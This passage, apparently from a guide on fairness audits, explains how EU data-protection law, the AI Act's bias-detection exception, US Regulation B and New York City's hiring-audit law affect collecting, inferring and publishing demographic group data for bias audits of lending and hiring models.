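Auditors collect group labels for the auxiliary sample, infer groups in the deployment data and may publish a result. The main privacy and legal rules affect these three steps differently.

| Rule | Auxiliary sample | Inference | Published result |
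|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Race and ethnicity need a legal exception | Probably the same | No effect if nobody is identifiable |
| EU AI Act, Article 4a | Allows collection under six conditions | Allows it under the same conditions | No duty to publish |
| US Regulation B | Bans asking, with exceptions | No ban on estimating | Publishing can end a legal privilege |
| New York City hiring rules | Require actual demographic data | Not accepted | Employers must publish group rates |

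### European rules on sensitive data

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. It also covers religion, health, sexual orientation and several other traits. It does not cover sex or age, so an audit comparing men and women needs only an ordinary legal basis for using personal data.

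The EU's Court of Justice has read the word "reveal" broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case (C-184/20), it held that publishing the name of a person's partner falls under Article 9 because readers could infer the person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), it held that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. An auditor therefore cannot avoid Article 9 by arguing that the group classifier is often wrong. Neither case concerned a probability calculated for a fairness audit, and it is still arguable whether a 48% probability reveals anyone's ethnicity. It is safer to assume that inferred groups count as sensitive data.

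Until July 2026, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act provided an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. Providers are companies that develop a system or have it developed, and high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. The exception now also covers deployers, such as a bank that buys its loan model from another company, and systems that are not high-risk. The processing must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions.

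- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
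- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

Under these conditions, a bank would find it hard to argue that it must record the ethnicity of all 10,000 applicants if a survey of 1,000 people and a quantifier can measure the disparity well enough. The conditions also restrict the survey. The bank could not rely on Article 4a to send the labelled records to an outside auditor, though it could measure the group classifier's error rates itself and send those. It might also have to delete the survey data after correcting a bias, and would then need a new survey to audit the next version of the model.

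The exception rests on the view that detecting bias is a matter of substantial public interest, one of the grounds for an exception in Article 9 of the GDPR. It permits audits but does not require deployers, or providers whose systems are not high-risk, to carry them out. A separate part of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), it still had to pass through the EU's legislative process in July 2026.

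### Asking US borrowers about race

In the United States, the main obstacle for a lender is collecting the auxiliary sample. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of the Regulation B that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a loan, with several exceptions.

Mortgage lenders must collect applicants' ethnicity, race and sex for many loans secured on a home. A CFPB rule with a compliance date of 1 January 2028 will require lenders to small businesses to collect the same details about the owners. A bank could use its mortgage records as an auxiliary sample for an audit of car loans. But mortgage applicants differ from car-loan applicants, so the group classifier's error rates might not be the same for both.

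A lender may also ask about any of these characteristics in a self-test, which is a voluntary check of its own compliance with the Act. It must tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal. It must also tell them if it will record some characteristics from their appearance or surname when they do not answer. A bank could build its auxiliary sample this way, but because answering is optional, the sample would be open to the selective disclosure described earlier.

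Regulation B's limits on requests for information do not stop a lender from estimating group shares from surnames and addresses it already has. Whether a lender collects new information or analyzes existing records also affects legal privilege, which prevents regulators and applicants from obtaining a self-test's results or using them in a case under the Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the privilege covers new information, such as answers to a survey of applicants, but not a statistical analysis of existing loan files. An audit that applied BISG to those files would therefore have no protection under this rule. It is less clear how the privilege would apply to ACC and EM estimates, which combine survey answers with loan files.

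To keep the privilege, a lender must take corrective action if the test shows that a violation is more likely than not. It loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any part of the results to the public, an applicant or a government agency, but it can share them with an independent auditor and can say that it ran a test. A bank that wanted to publish its estimated disparity would have to weigh openness against the risk of giving its opponents evidence to use in court.

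There is also a dispute over what such a result would prove. The CFPB's April 2026 rule on disparate impact does not forbid measuring a disparity. It remains unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the Act, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the changes, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). In October, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second lawsuit against the rule in a federal court in Massachusetts, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

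### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City is stricter about inference. Its Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. The employer must publish a summary of selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the ratio of each group's rate to the highest group's rate.

In guidance issued in 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection ruled out inferred or imputed demographic data for these audits. Auditors have to use actual data about the people the tool assessed. If there is too little of it for a statistically meaningful audit, they may use test data, and the summary must explain where the test data came from. The ratios exclude candidates whose group is unknown, but the employer must report how many there are.

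An employer therefore cannot use ACC, EM or BISG to produce the required figures. The rule avoids errors from inferring candidates' groups, but it does not correct for selective disclosure. Candidates who decline to state their race may fare differently from those who answer. Where privacy law permits, an employer could still use a quantifier internally to estimate group rates among the candidates missing from the published ratios.
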